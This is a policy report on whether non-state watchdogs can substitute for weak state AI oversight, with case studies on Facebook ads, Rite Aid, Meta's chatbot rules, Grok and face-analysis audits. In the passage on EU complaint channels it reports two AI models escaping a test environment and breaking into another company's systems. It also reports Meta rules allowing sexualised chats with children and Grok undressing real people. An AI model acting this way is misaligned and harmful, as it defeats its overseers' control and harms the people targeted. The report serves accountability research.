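# Can non-state watchdogs substitute for weak state capacity in AI oversight?

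## What does AI oversight require of a state?

AI oversight means checking that the companies and public agencies that build or use artificial intelligence obey the law and do not harm people, and putting things right when they fail. Regulators and courts are formally responsible for this, but many of the problems have been found by watchdogs, which are bodies outside the state and the company concerned that examine AI systems in the public interest. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists findings by outside parties on tenant screening, hiring, child welfare, criminal justice and online advertising, and connects them with voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits and product recalls.

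Several kinds of organisation and individual do this work. Newsrooms investigate systems through leaked documents, records requests and their own tests. Campaign groups collect complaints from affected people, publish investigations and go to court. Academic auditors, mostly university teams, measure a system's behaviour to answer a stated question, such as whether it makes more errors for one group than for another. Bug bounty researchers report flaws to a company, which pays them and sets the scope of their work. Nonprofit evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually with the developer's cooperation. Auditors whom a company hires to examine its own products differ from all of these because the client selects and pays them.

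Whether watchdogs could do a regulator's work where the regulator is weak depends on what that work consists of.

### The tasks of oversight

Oversight is a bundle of at least seven tasks, and private bodies are much better placed for some than for others.

| Task | What a watchdog can do alone | What needs public authority |
|---|---|---|
| Setting binding rules | Write standards that companies may adopt | Bind companies that never agreed |
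| Compelling information | Ask, test from outside, use leaks and records laws | Order a company to hand over documents, code or testimony |
| Detecting harm | A great deal, where the harm shows from outside | Find harms that only internal records reveal |
| Verifying claims | Test a system as far as its access allows | Guarantee access to the system's internals |
| Imposing penalties | Damage a reputation | Fine a company or bar its product |
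| Securing remedies | Press for voluntary change, or sue | Order correction, withdrawal or compensation |
| Covering every firm | Pick targets by interest, funding and ease of access | Impose a duty to check the whole market, and pay for it |

The last row differs from the others because no law stops a private body from inspecting every firm in a market, and in some industries private inspectors do routine work. Raji and colleagues' survey of audit schemes outside AI includes private parties that check children's toys as well as public agencies that inspect nursing homes. But these inspectors work within schemes that define whom they must check and against what standard. A newsroom has no such duty and may never take an interest in a dull company with a harmful product.

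*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, makes the most detailed proposal for dividing verification work between public and private bodies. It compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, including aviation safety and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies took a larger part where the risks were severe and uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. For advanced AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need white-box access, which means inspecting a system's internals, such as its parameters or code. Under public oversight, private evaluators could audit companies' governance and security and run tests with black-box access, which means only sending inputs and seeing outputs.

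Nine cases can show a pattern but not that it works, and Stein and colleagues say they did not measure effectiveness. The private auditors in their study are mostly commercial firms. Civil society and academic auditors have no category of their own, though Stein and colleagues think the category of publicly appointed auditors could be extended to include them. The study therefore supports private testing within a public scheme, which is quite different from leaving the testing to whichever campaign groups are available.

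A watchdog is a *substitute* for a regulator if its work achieves the result without one, and a *complement* if its work matters because a regulator or court uses it. One organisation can be both. A newsroom acts as a substitute if its story shames a company into withdrawing a product, and as a complement if the same story leads to a fine.

### Lack of means and lack of will

State capacity is the staff, expertise, money, legal powers and functioning institutions a state needs to carry out its rules. Passing a law supplies only the legal powers. A government may also have the capacity, or be able to get it, and decide not to act. Lack of capacity and lack of will look the same from the outside, since no regulator acts in either case, but a watchdog can do different things about each. A university team can save an agency short of investigators months of work by giving it a finished analysis,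 but the same analysis won't lead an unwilling government to act unless publicity puts it under pressure.

The forewords to the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), which compares how 135 countries and jurisdictions govern AI, give different explanations for low implementation in developing countries. Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme attributes it to structural conditions such as financing, infrastructure and technical evaluation capacity, and warns against reading it simply as a lack of ambition. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, thinks that talk of a "capacity deficit" misses the point. Peru has written one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South, so legal skill is evidently available. Dhar argues that such countries lack bargaining power over technologies that they depend on and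 cannot yet replace.

Opp also mentions bargaining power, which fits neither category well. A government with competent lawyers and a sincere wish to regulate can still hold back because it cannot risk losing a supplier.

Rich jurisdictions can also have problems of both means and will. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that staff and budget constraints had hampered enforcement of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The reporting also found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that the European Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate more.

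### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists distinguish between "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight, terms that Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz introduced in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In police patrol oversight, the US Congress examines a sample of a federal agency's activities on its own initiative, looking for violations. In fire alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures through which citizens and interest groups can examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek remedies from agencies, courts or Congress itself. The article argues that Congress seemed to neglect oversight only because it preferred the fire alarm form, which took less of its time and effort.

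They expected legislators to favour alarms for practical reasons. With patrols, legislators spend time on conduct that troubles no constituent, and because they examine only a sample, they miss some conduct that does. With alarms, complainants do much of the work of detecting problems, and legislators can step in when there is a grievance to settle and earn credit for settling it.

AI regulators can also patrol, by testing models on a schedule, or respond to alarms, for example by opening a case after a newspaper story. Raji and colleagues observe that public inspections in other industries tend to follow complaints or rough estimates of risk instead of covering everyone, because regulators have limited capacity. A weaker state's oversight is therefore likely to depend more on alarms and on whoever raises them.

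A watchdog's alarm is useful only if somebody responds. In the arrangement that McCubbins and Schwartz described, Congress could respond through its power over the agencies' budgets and statutes, and courts could grant remedies. Without a government response, customers may still leave, investors may worry and the company may change course to calm them. That pressure is sometimes enough, but it works less well when the company has no consumer brand to protect, or when the people harmed are not its customers, as with tenants whom a landlord's screening software rejects.

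Alarms also work better for some people than for others. People with an organised group behind them can complain effectively, while someone rejected for a job by an algorithm may never learn that an algorithm was involved. Patrols miss other kinds of problems. According to Raji and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST regularly tested face recognition software for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups, and began doing so only after an academic audit raised the issue.

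European law now provides for both methods. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that any person or organisation may complain to the EU's AI Office about suspected violations within its remit, and that whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models have separate channels. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which can also raise alarms. Yet when two OpenAI models got out of a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it "from a corporate blog post".

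### How large the gap is

Adams and colleagues provide the broadest measurement of what states do with their AI rules. Researchers in each country gathered more than 68,000 data points in total from public evidence covering November 2023 to September 2025. The average score was about 35 out of 100, with 55 for the Global North and 27 for the Global South. Where a country had an active framework on one of the study's topics, such as children's rights or impact assessments, researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases, with 66% in the North and 45% in the South.

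The 55% is a share of country-topic pairs, so it does not mean that 55% of countries enforce their rules. It is also generous, because training courses and workshops count as implementation, and these were the most common activity, found in 70 countries. Independent oversight bodies were found in only 28 countries (a later chapter gives 29), and monitoring and evaluation systems in 22. A researcher working from public documents could miss a regulator that works quietly, which would make these figures too low, but an independent body that the public cannot find is unlikely to handle many complaints.

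The headline score is a poor proxy for state capacity. Government policy makes up 60% of it, background conditions such as the rule of law 30%, and civil society engagement 10%, so active campaign groups slightly raise a country's score. The counts of institutions are a better guide to whether anyone would respond to a warning.

Where AI frameworks existed, they were binding in 22% of cases in the Global South and 58% in the North. EU law produced 51 of the 76 gains in enforceability since the first edition of the study. Fewer than a third of countries had a working mechanism for civil society to monitor, advise on or take part in AI governance, so in most countries watchdogs have no official channel for reporting what they find.

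About 58% of countries had a framework on the transparency of AI systems, but only 18% required the government to disclose its own systems. This gap suggests a lack of political will more than a lack of capacity, because keeping a public list of the algorithms that ministries use takes some staff and persistence but far less expertise than testing a company's model.

### The public bodies that examine advanced AI

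Three public bodies matter most for overseeing the most capable models in Europe and the United States, and they have very different mixes of power and resources.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes its escalating powers. Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and information. If these do not settle the matter, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, with access that can include source code. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a risk and, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to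 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. Newsrooms and universities cannot issue such requests.

The Office's staff is small for the job, and the reported counts differ slightly. Before the powers took effect, the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 for the unit that would use the new powers. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026)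 reported that the Office was adding 38 people. The safety unit still had only about 40 people in the account Uuk summarised in October, so the recruits may not have arrived, or may have gone to other units.

On any of these counts, the unit has far fewer staff than analysts think it needs. The think tank Pour Demain, whose work Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of public employees for auditing. Christoph adds that the pool of independent experts able to assess such models is even smaller, so the Office cannot simply fill the gap with outside experts.

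Enforcement institutions are less complete at the national level than at the EU level. National authorities handle much of the enforcement on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission of their single point of contact for this enforcement.

Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, started with money and staff but no comparable powers. Its initial funding was £100 million, more than double the €46.5 million that Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave for the EU office in 2025. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, put the institute's staff at over 150, when about 30 people in the AI Office were working on the AI Act. But the institute is a research body and needs developers' agreement to access their models.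 The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Department of Commerce formed in 2025 from an earlier safety institute, also tests models under voluntary agreements. It was formed without the power to fine developers or force them to give access to a model.

On the seven tasks, the British and American bodies resemble well-connected nonprofit evaluators more than they resemble the AI Office. They can verify a good deal, but if a developer refuses to cooperate, they have to persuade it.

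### Three answers to the question of substitution

The most ambitious case for watchdogs is that they can form an independent third force. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an essay by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, calls for a "third way" made up of oversight boards, civil society watchdogs, academic labs and councils of users. It argues that companies abandon safety promises when competitors press them, citing Anthropic's 2026 revision of its policy on when to train and release models, and that governments overreach, as Gabon did when it suspended Facebook and TikTok in the name of fighting false information. The essay's best point is that a stronger regulator is not obviously good news for people who live under a government like that.

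The proposed model is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on users' posts. Its rulings on individual cases bind the company and have made it reverse decisions. The essay concedes that Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds the Board, that Meta chose many of the first members and that the Board's wider recommendations are not binding. A more basic difficulty is that the rulings bind Meta because Meta agreed to be bound, so a company can avoid this kind of oversight by declining to set up a board. To reduce the dependence on one company's money, the essay suggests an industry-wide fund, comparing it to the funds that expanded internet access and to auctions of radio spectrum, both of which governments created.

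Adams and colleagues disagree that watchdogs can substitute for the state, though they value them highly. They write that where implementation is weak, civil society often becomes essential for making harms visible and challenging misuse, but it cannot "substitute for state accountability". Even to play a supporting role, it needs resources, access to information and official channels for influence. On this view, watchdogs complement the state, which has to equip them if it wants their help. This position fits the division of tasks well, but it is less helpful to people whose government will not act soon, since an imperfect substitute may be their only protection.

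The third answer is a warning that relying on watchdogs can excuse state inaction. Dhar argues that once nearly every government can point to a commitment in a policy document, the pressure to turn it into protection begins to fade. Outside scrutiny could have the same effect if ministers can say that somebody is already looking. Raji and colleagues quote the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee, who suggested in 2021 that third-party watchdogs and attentive shareholders might work "perhaps even better than regulations", because no government could evaluate every company. They also show how a company can use a watchdog's method to defend itself. The face recognition firm Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy under a test that it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, while it still faced legal challenges over how it had collected its photographs.

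That example concerns a company, and evidence that governments behave the same way is harder to find. The evidence would have to show a regulator dropping inspections or leaving posts empty because outsiders were already doing the work. A government that acted only because outsiders had embarrassed it would be evidence against the warning.

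## What have journalists and campaign groups uncovered?

Governments acted after several of the best-known investigations of commercial AI, though some took years, and one department closed its inquiry while the problem persisted. Journalists and campaign groups gathered their evidence by buying advertisements, visiting shops, obtaining internal documents and sampling public posts. Each method limited what they could prove, which affected how much work remained for a regulator.

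### Housing advertisements on Facebook

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom in New York, needed only an advertiser's account to run the test reported in *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*. In October 2016, its reporters bought a Facebook advertisement aimed at people looking for a home and used a menu of "Ethnic Affinities" to hide it from anyone whom Facebook associated with African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved the order 15 minutes later. The federal Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing advertisements that show a preference based on race, religion, sex and several other characteristics, and a civil rights lawyer who saw the menu called it "massively illegal".

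Facebook replied that its policies already prohibited discrimination and that an affinity was not a race, because the company inferred it from the pages and posts that people liked. It also said that an advertiser might have an innocent reason to exclude the Hispanic group from a campaign in English, such as comparing the results with those of the same campaign in Spanish.

ProPublica acknowledged in a clarification that its test advertisement was in Facebook's housing categories but did not offer housing. The reporters had proved that Facebook sold advertisers the ability to exclude people by race when targeting house hunters, but not yet that it would approve a discriminatory advertisement for an actual home.

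The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, began to examine Facebook's practices. Two weeks after the story, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016), the company promised to stop advertisers from using ethnicity as a filter for housing, jobs and credit. In February 2017 it announced that it had built an automated system to enforce the ban. Advertisers who selected their audience by other characteristics would have to certify that they were obeying the law.

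In November 2017 ProPublica tested whether the system worked. Its reporters bought dozens of advertisements for rental housing, including a fictional flat in New York, and excluded groups such as African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved all of them within three minutes, except one that excluded people interested in Islam, which it approved after 22 minutes. It also accepted an advertisement aimed only at Brooklyn postcodes with white majorities. HUD had already closed its inquiry when a company vice president admitted "a failure in our enforcement", blamed a technical fault and said the system had flagged millions of other advertisements.

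Campaign groups revived the matter in court when the National Fair Housing Alliance sued Facebook in March 2018. That August, the Department of Justice filed a statement of interest in the case and HUD opened its own formal complaint. Facebook settled with several civil rights and housing organisations in March 2019. ACLU (2019) noted that the settlement would address many of the practices HUD was about to challenge, including the discriminatory targeting options. HUD charged the company on 28 March, days after the settlement.

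The government's case also went beyond what ProPublica had tested. HUD (2019) alleged that Facebook's own software used protected characteristics to choose who would see an advertisement, even if the advertiser wanted a broad audience. By buying advertisements, ProPublica's reporters could see which audiences Facebook let them select, but not who the software then showed the advertisements to. Facebook said HUD had no evidence of this. It also told ProPublica that it had declined, on privacy grounds, to give HUD data about who was seeing the advertisements.

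The parties settled the case in June 2022, after Facebook's parent company had renamed itself Meta. According to the Justice Department, Meta had to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act but a trivial sum for a company of its size. The other terms were far more demanding. Meta had to stop using a tool that found new audiences resembling an advertiser's existing one, and build a system to reduce racial, ethnic and sex differences between the audience an advertiser chose and the people who saw the ad. The parties would select an outside reviewer to check compliance. Meta had to give the reviewer any information needed for those checks, and a court would settle disputes.

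Guidehouse, the firm that took on this role, issued five compliance reports between June 2023 and October 2024, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case. The department had said in January 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Guidehouse could ask for the data, whereas ProPublica had needed to buy more advertisements to learn whether Facebook had kept its promise.

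### Facial recognition in pharmacies

Between October 2019 and July 2020, journalists from the news agency Reuters visited all 75 stores of the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid in Manhattan and central Los Angeles. They looked for facial recognition equipment and asked employees about it. Reuters (2020) then used census figures to describe the population within a quarter of a mile of each Manhattan store and within three quarters of a mile of each store in Los Angeles, which is less dense.

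Reuters journalists found facial recognition equipment in 33 of the 75 Rite Aid stores. According to Gizmodo's summary of the investigation, 17 of 25 stores in poorer areas had it (68%), compared with 10 of 40 in richer areas (25%). Reuters could not classify the areas around the other ten stores, six of which had the equipment. Across the country, Rite Aid had used the technology in about 200 stores over eight years. Someone with access to a 2013 planning document also read it aloud to a reporter. Of the 65 stores in the first large rollout, 52 were in areas where the largest group was Black or Latino.

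These numbers show where Rite Aid put its cameras, but not why it chose those stores or how often the system accused the wrong person. For evidence of errors, Reuters had to rely on people who had worked with the technology, such as a Detroit employee who said it "doesn't pick up Black people well". The head of FaceFirst, which supplied the earlier of two systems, complained of "extensive factual inaccuracies" and sources that lacked credibility.

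Rite Aid told Reuters that the system existed only to prevent crime, that people reviewed its matches and that signs informed customers, but the reporters had found no signs in more than a third of the 75 stores. The company also said it had switched the cameras off everywhere, partly because of "a larger industry conversation". Fortune (2023) credits the Reuters investigation with triggering that decision. Rite Aid's own explanation has some support, though. That summer, after the police killing of George Floyd, IBM abandoned facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. Reuters' questions may have determined when Rite Aid gave up a technology that had already become an embarrassment.

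In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, filed a complaint alleging that Rite Aid's system had produced thousands of false matches, and that these were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian communities than in mostly white ones. It also alleged that employees acting on false matches had followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police, and that Rite Aid had not tested the technology's accuracy before using it and had discouraged staff from telling customers about it. In one example from the FTC, employees in the Bronx uploaded one photograph in May 2020, and over the next several months it set off more than 1,000 alerts, 99% of them in the Los Angeles area.

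No one in a Manhattan store could have seen any of this, because in any single store an alert about one photograph looks like an ordinary mistake. Someone would need the whole chain's records to see that the system was matching one face with strangers on the other side of the country.

The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and to tell its contractors to do the same. According to The Record, Rite Aid said that the technology had been a limited pilot and that it had stopped using it before the FTC began to investigate. If so, the practice ended because of the reporting, or at least around the same time, and the settlement then kept Rite Aid from resuming it. The terms the FTC announced included no compensation for the customers whom staff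 had wrongly accused.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked document of more than 200 pages in which Meta set out what its chatbots could say (carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to praise the body of a bare-chested child of eight as "a masterpiece", but barred it from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or to write a false story about a living person if it added a disclaimer.

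The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. A company can usually answer such a story by calling the conversations errors or the result of unusual prompts. The document made that answer much harder to give, because Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules it contained. It could not show how often children had such conversations, or how closely the chatbots followed the rules.

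Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said that the passages on romantic roleplay with children were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters sent its questions. But it had not revised some other passages that Reuters had pointed out. It also declined to provide the new version, so the public could not verify the correction.

Politicians responded within a day. On 15 August, Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, announced an investigation by the Senate subcommittee he chaired. He demanded every draft of the rules, records of incidents involving minors and documents showing who decided to change the policy, all by 19 September. These demands roughly indicate what one leaked document had not revealed.

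Ten days later, 44 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI and smaller makers of companion chatbots such as Replika and Chai AI. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) cites the Meta documents as a reason for the letter. Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'* reports that the attorneys general warned the companies they would be "held accountable" and conceded that officials had been too slow to deal with the harm social networks did to children.

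The FTC followed on 11 September (Ortutay, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*), ordering seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Character Technologies, to explain how they tested their chatbots, limited children's use of them and made money from users' engagement. The FTC could demand answers from all seven, whereas Reuters had obtained one company's rules. But the orders did not require any company to change a chatbot. The FTC issued them under a power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, and such studies can take years to produce a report (Insurance Journal, 2025, *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids*).

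Larger child safety cases came a year later, but they shouldn't be credited to the leaked rules. Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states, potentially worth about $18 billion, required changes to Facebook and Instagram, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). In October, eight states sued a different company, OpenAI, over ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Reuters probably helped turn officials' attention from social media to chatbots, but it is hard to say how much.

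### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real people to undress them or put them in bikinis, and would post the results publicly. Anyone on X could see this, so no reporter had to uncover it, but it was unclear how many such images there were.

Two nonprofit groups sampled images that Grok had produced. AI Forensics, a European organisation that investigates algorithms, examined about 20,000 images produced between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women, and about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X had sued over earlier research, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X over 11 days.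 From the share that were sexualised, it estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

With 20,000 images drawn at random, chance could shift the estimate of 3 million by only a percent or so. The figure of 23,000 for children is less certain because it rests on roughly 100 sampled images, each representing about 230. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Judging age from a picture adds further error, which can't be calculated from the sample size.

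CCDH's definitions matter more than its sampling. The group counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as well as more explicit ones, and did not examine the prompts. Its total therefore includes pictures of invented people and pictures that their subjects may have wanted, so it is not a count of victims. The total also excludes images made privately in Grok's separate app.

Several authorities acted before CCDH published its estimate on 22 January. India's technology ministry sent X a formal notice on 2 January, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. X had meanwhile restricted image generation on the network to paying subscribers, and then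 announced that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothes.

So the sampling measured the scale of a harm that officials already knew about, rather than alerting them to a new one. That measurement can help a regulator judge how serious a breach was, and help anyone dispute a company's claim that the problem is rare.

### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, described a similar gap in his own household. Many people concluded that the algorithm that set the limits discriminated against women. Goldman Sachs replied that it assessed each applicant individually and did not consider sex.

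New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation within days and published its results in March 2021. It examined the bank's records and its data on nearly 400,000 applicants in New York, and found no unlawful discrimination. Men and women with similar credit histories received similar outcomes. Spouses who shared their finances could still have very different credit histories, for example if one had few accounts in their own name. The department did criticise the bank for poor customer service and for failing to explain its decisions.

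The couples had reason to complain, because their credit limits did differ and the bank could not give them a satisfactory explanation. But they were wrong to infer a pattern from a handful of cases, and outsiders could not correct the mistake because Goldman Sachs held the applications. Only an authority with access to the bank's data could clear the company convincingly, since few people believed its own denial and a newspaper could have done little more than gather further anecdotes on each side.

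One example was enough in the Facebook case because the law prohibited what the reporters bought, and one document was enough to show what Meta's rules allowed. But whether a lender treats women worse than men with the same credit history depends on thousands of decisions, so one couple's experience cannot settle it.

### Who moved first

Companies made their first changes much sooner than authorities reached a result that bound them.

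| Case | First change by the company | First step by an authority | Most significant official result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook advertisements | Promise two weeks after the story | HUD inquiry in autumn 2016, later closed | Court-supervised settlement after five years and eight months |
| Rite Aid | Cameras off by the time of publication | FTC investigation, after the switch-off by Rite Aid's account | Five-year ban after three years and five months |
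| Meta's chatbot rules | Passages removed before publication | Senate investigation the day after | FTC orders for information after four weeks |
| Grok | Limits from 9 January 2026 | Indian notice on 2 January | Temporary national blocks within the first two weeks of January |
| Apple Card | None needed on discrimination | New York investigation within days | Company cleared after 16 months |

Rite Aid and Meta, in the case of its chatbot rules, made changes before any authority is known to have acted. Both did so while reporters were still asking questions, which suggests they wanted to be able to say in the story that the practice had ended. Newsrooms have the most influence at that moment, and companies can easily use it to their advantage. Facebook made its promise after HUD had started looking into the matter, so the story may not have been the only cause. X acted under pressure from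 several governments at once.

The early changes also differed in quality. Switching off a camera prevents any further harm from it, and a visitor to the shop can check that it is off. Facebook's promise concerned software that only the company could inspect, and ProPublica found a year later that the promise had failed. Meta's revision was partial and unpublished. A watchdog seems best able to substitute for a regulator when the practice is simple, the company can stop it entirely, and outsiders can see that it has stopped. Rite Aid's cameras met those conditions, but even in that case it was the FTC that barred their return.

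How quickly HUD acted against Facebook depended on its willingness as well as its capacity. It had the legal power to pursue the company in 2017 but closed its inquiry, then brought a charge in 2019 after private groups had sued. The law and the secretary, Ben Carson, were the same both times. ProPublica's second investigation and the housing groups' lawsuit affected the department's willingness to act more than its ability to do so.

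### The harms that reporters find

All of these cases involve well-known products and harms that a reader can grasp in a sentence, such as a menu for excluding Black house hunters or a rule that lets a chatbot flirt with a child. Editors have good reasons to prefer such stories, since readers care about companies they use and a clear example is easier to defend against a libel claim. But a harm's visibility is a poor measure of its seriousness. A renter wrongly rated as risky by a little-known software supplier may suffer more than someone who sees the wrong advertisement.

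Even visible harms can last for years. Rite Aid's cameras hung in shops that anyone could enter, yet the programme was about eight years old when Reuters reported on it. When a bank or an employer calculates a score on its own computers, reporters have no camera to notice. Newsrooms can investigate scores where public records exist, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, which US courts used to predict reoffending. But companies seldom have to publish similar records about their customers.

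Geography also limits what journalists can uncover. Reuters spent ten months visiting 75 Rite Aid stores in two cities and found the equipment in 33 of them, but the chain had used it in about 200 stores across the country. Focusing on two cities was sensible for a newsroom with limited staff, but it left the rest of the chain and every rival chain unexamined. After a leak from one chatbot company, attorneys general were able to widen the inquiry to 13 companies by writing to them, although a letter does not amount to an inspection either.

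These few famous cases cannot show how often journalism works, because people remember investigations that led to a ban or a settlement and forget those that led nowhere. They also cannot show how many complaints are like the one about the Apple Card, because most never get an investigation that could prove them wrong.

The largest gap is in detecting differences that appear only when someone compares many outcomes. ProPublica's reporters found Facebook's exclusion menu because it was visible on the screen. HUD later alleged that the delivery software itself sorted people by race and sex. No advertiser had asked for such sorting, and users could not have noticed it because people do not know which advertisements they have not seen.

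## What have academic auditors shown?

Academic auditors are well placed to find harms that reporters tend to miss, because they can compare thousands of outcomes. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into four stages: deciding which harm to look for, choosing the standard the system should meet, measuring its performance, and taking the result to people who might act on it. Only some audits lead to any accountability. The best-known academic audits are known for their measurements. The choice of standard gets less attention, although people can still disagree about it when they agree on all the measurements.

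### Errors in face analysis

In spring 2017, Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested three commercial programs that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. They suspected that good overall scores were hiding failures, since one widely used US government test set consisted of about 80% lighter-skinned people. For *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), they therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type.

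The programs, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (under the name Face++), were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall. None had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but the rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM.

To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the results, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were of good quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and every mistake Microsoft's program made on these portraits was about a darker-skinned woman.

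The auditors sent their results to the companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press reported them. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same three products and added one each from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
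|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three named companies had released new versions within about seven months, and two had nearly closed the gap. Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. This is good evidence that naming companies gets them to improve, but the comparison wasn't an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, and two companies make a very small comparison group.

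Some of the improvement may also be specific to this test. The auditors had not given the companies their photographs, but the portraits came from public government websites and the first paper contained everything needed to rebuild the test, so a company could have tuned its program to those faces. IBM also published a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women than the auditors did, 3.5% on its own version of the test. It counted only guesses with a confidence score above 99%, whereas the auditors counted all guesses.

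Face recognition still had racial disparities after guesses about gender improved. NIST later tested 189 algorithms and found that some wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or African-American than when they were white. IBM's effort to improve its training data also created a new problem, because it collected a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

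IBM and Microsoft soon withdrew or cut back their audited products. In June 2020, IBM withdrew its general-purpose facial recognition and analysis products, as Meyer (2020) reported in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*. Raji told Built In, for *IBM, Amazon’s Facial Recognition Action Draws Praise, Skepticism*, that IBM had quietly closed its public service the previous September. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022) announced that its face analysis service would stop classifying gender and that existing customers would lose the feature by June 2023. According to Fortune (2022), Microsoft kept the technology in accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, which describes objects for people with impaired vision.

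Microsoft thus gave up a feature that it had almost perfected by the audit's standard of equal accuracy. But some critics objected to software guessing a person's gender at all, and greater accuracy could not resolve that objection.

### Health costs as a stand-in for need

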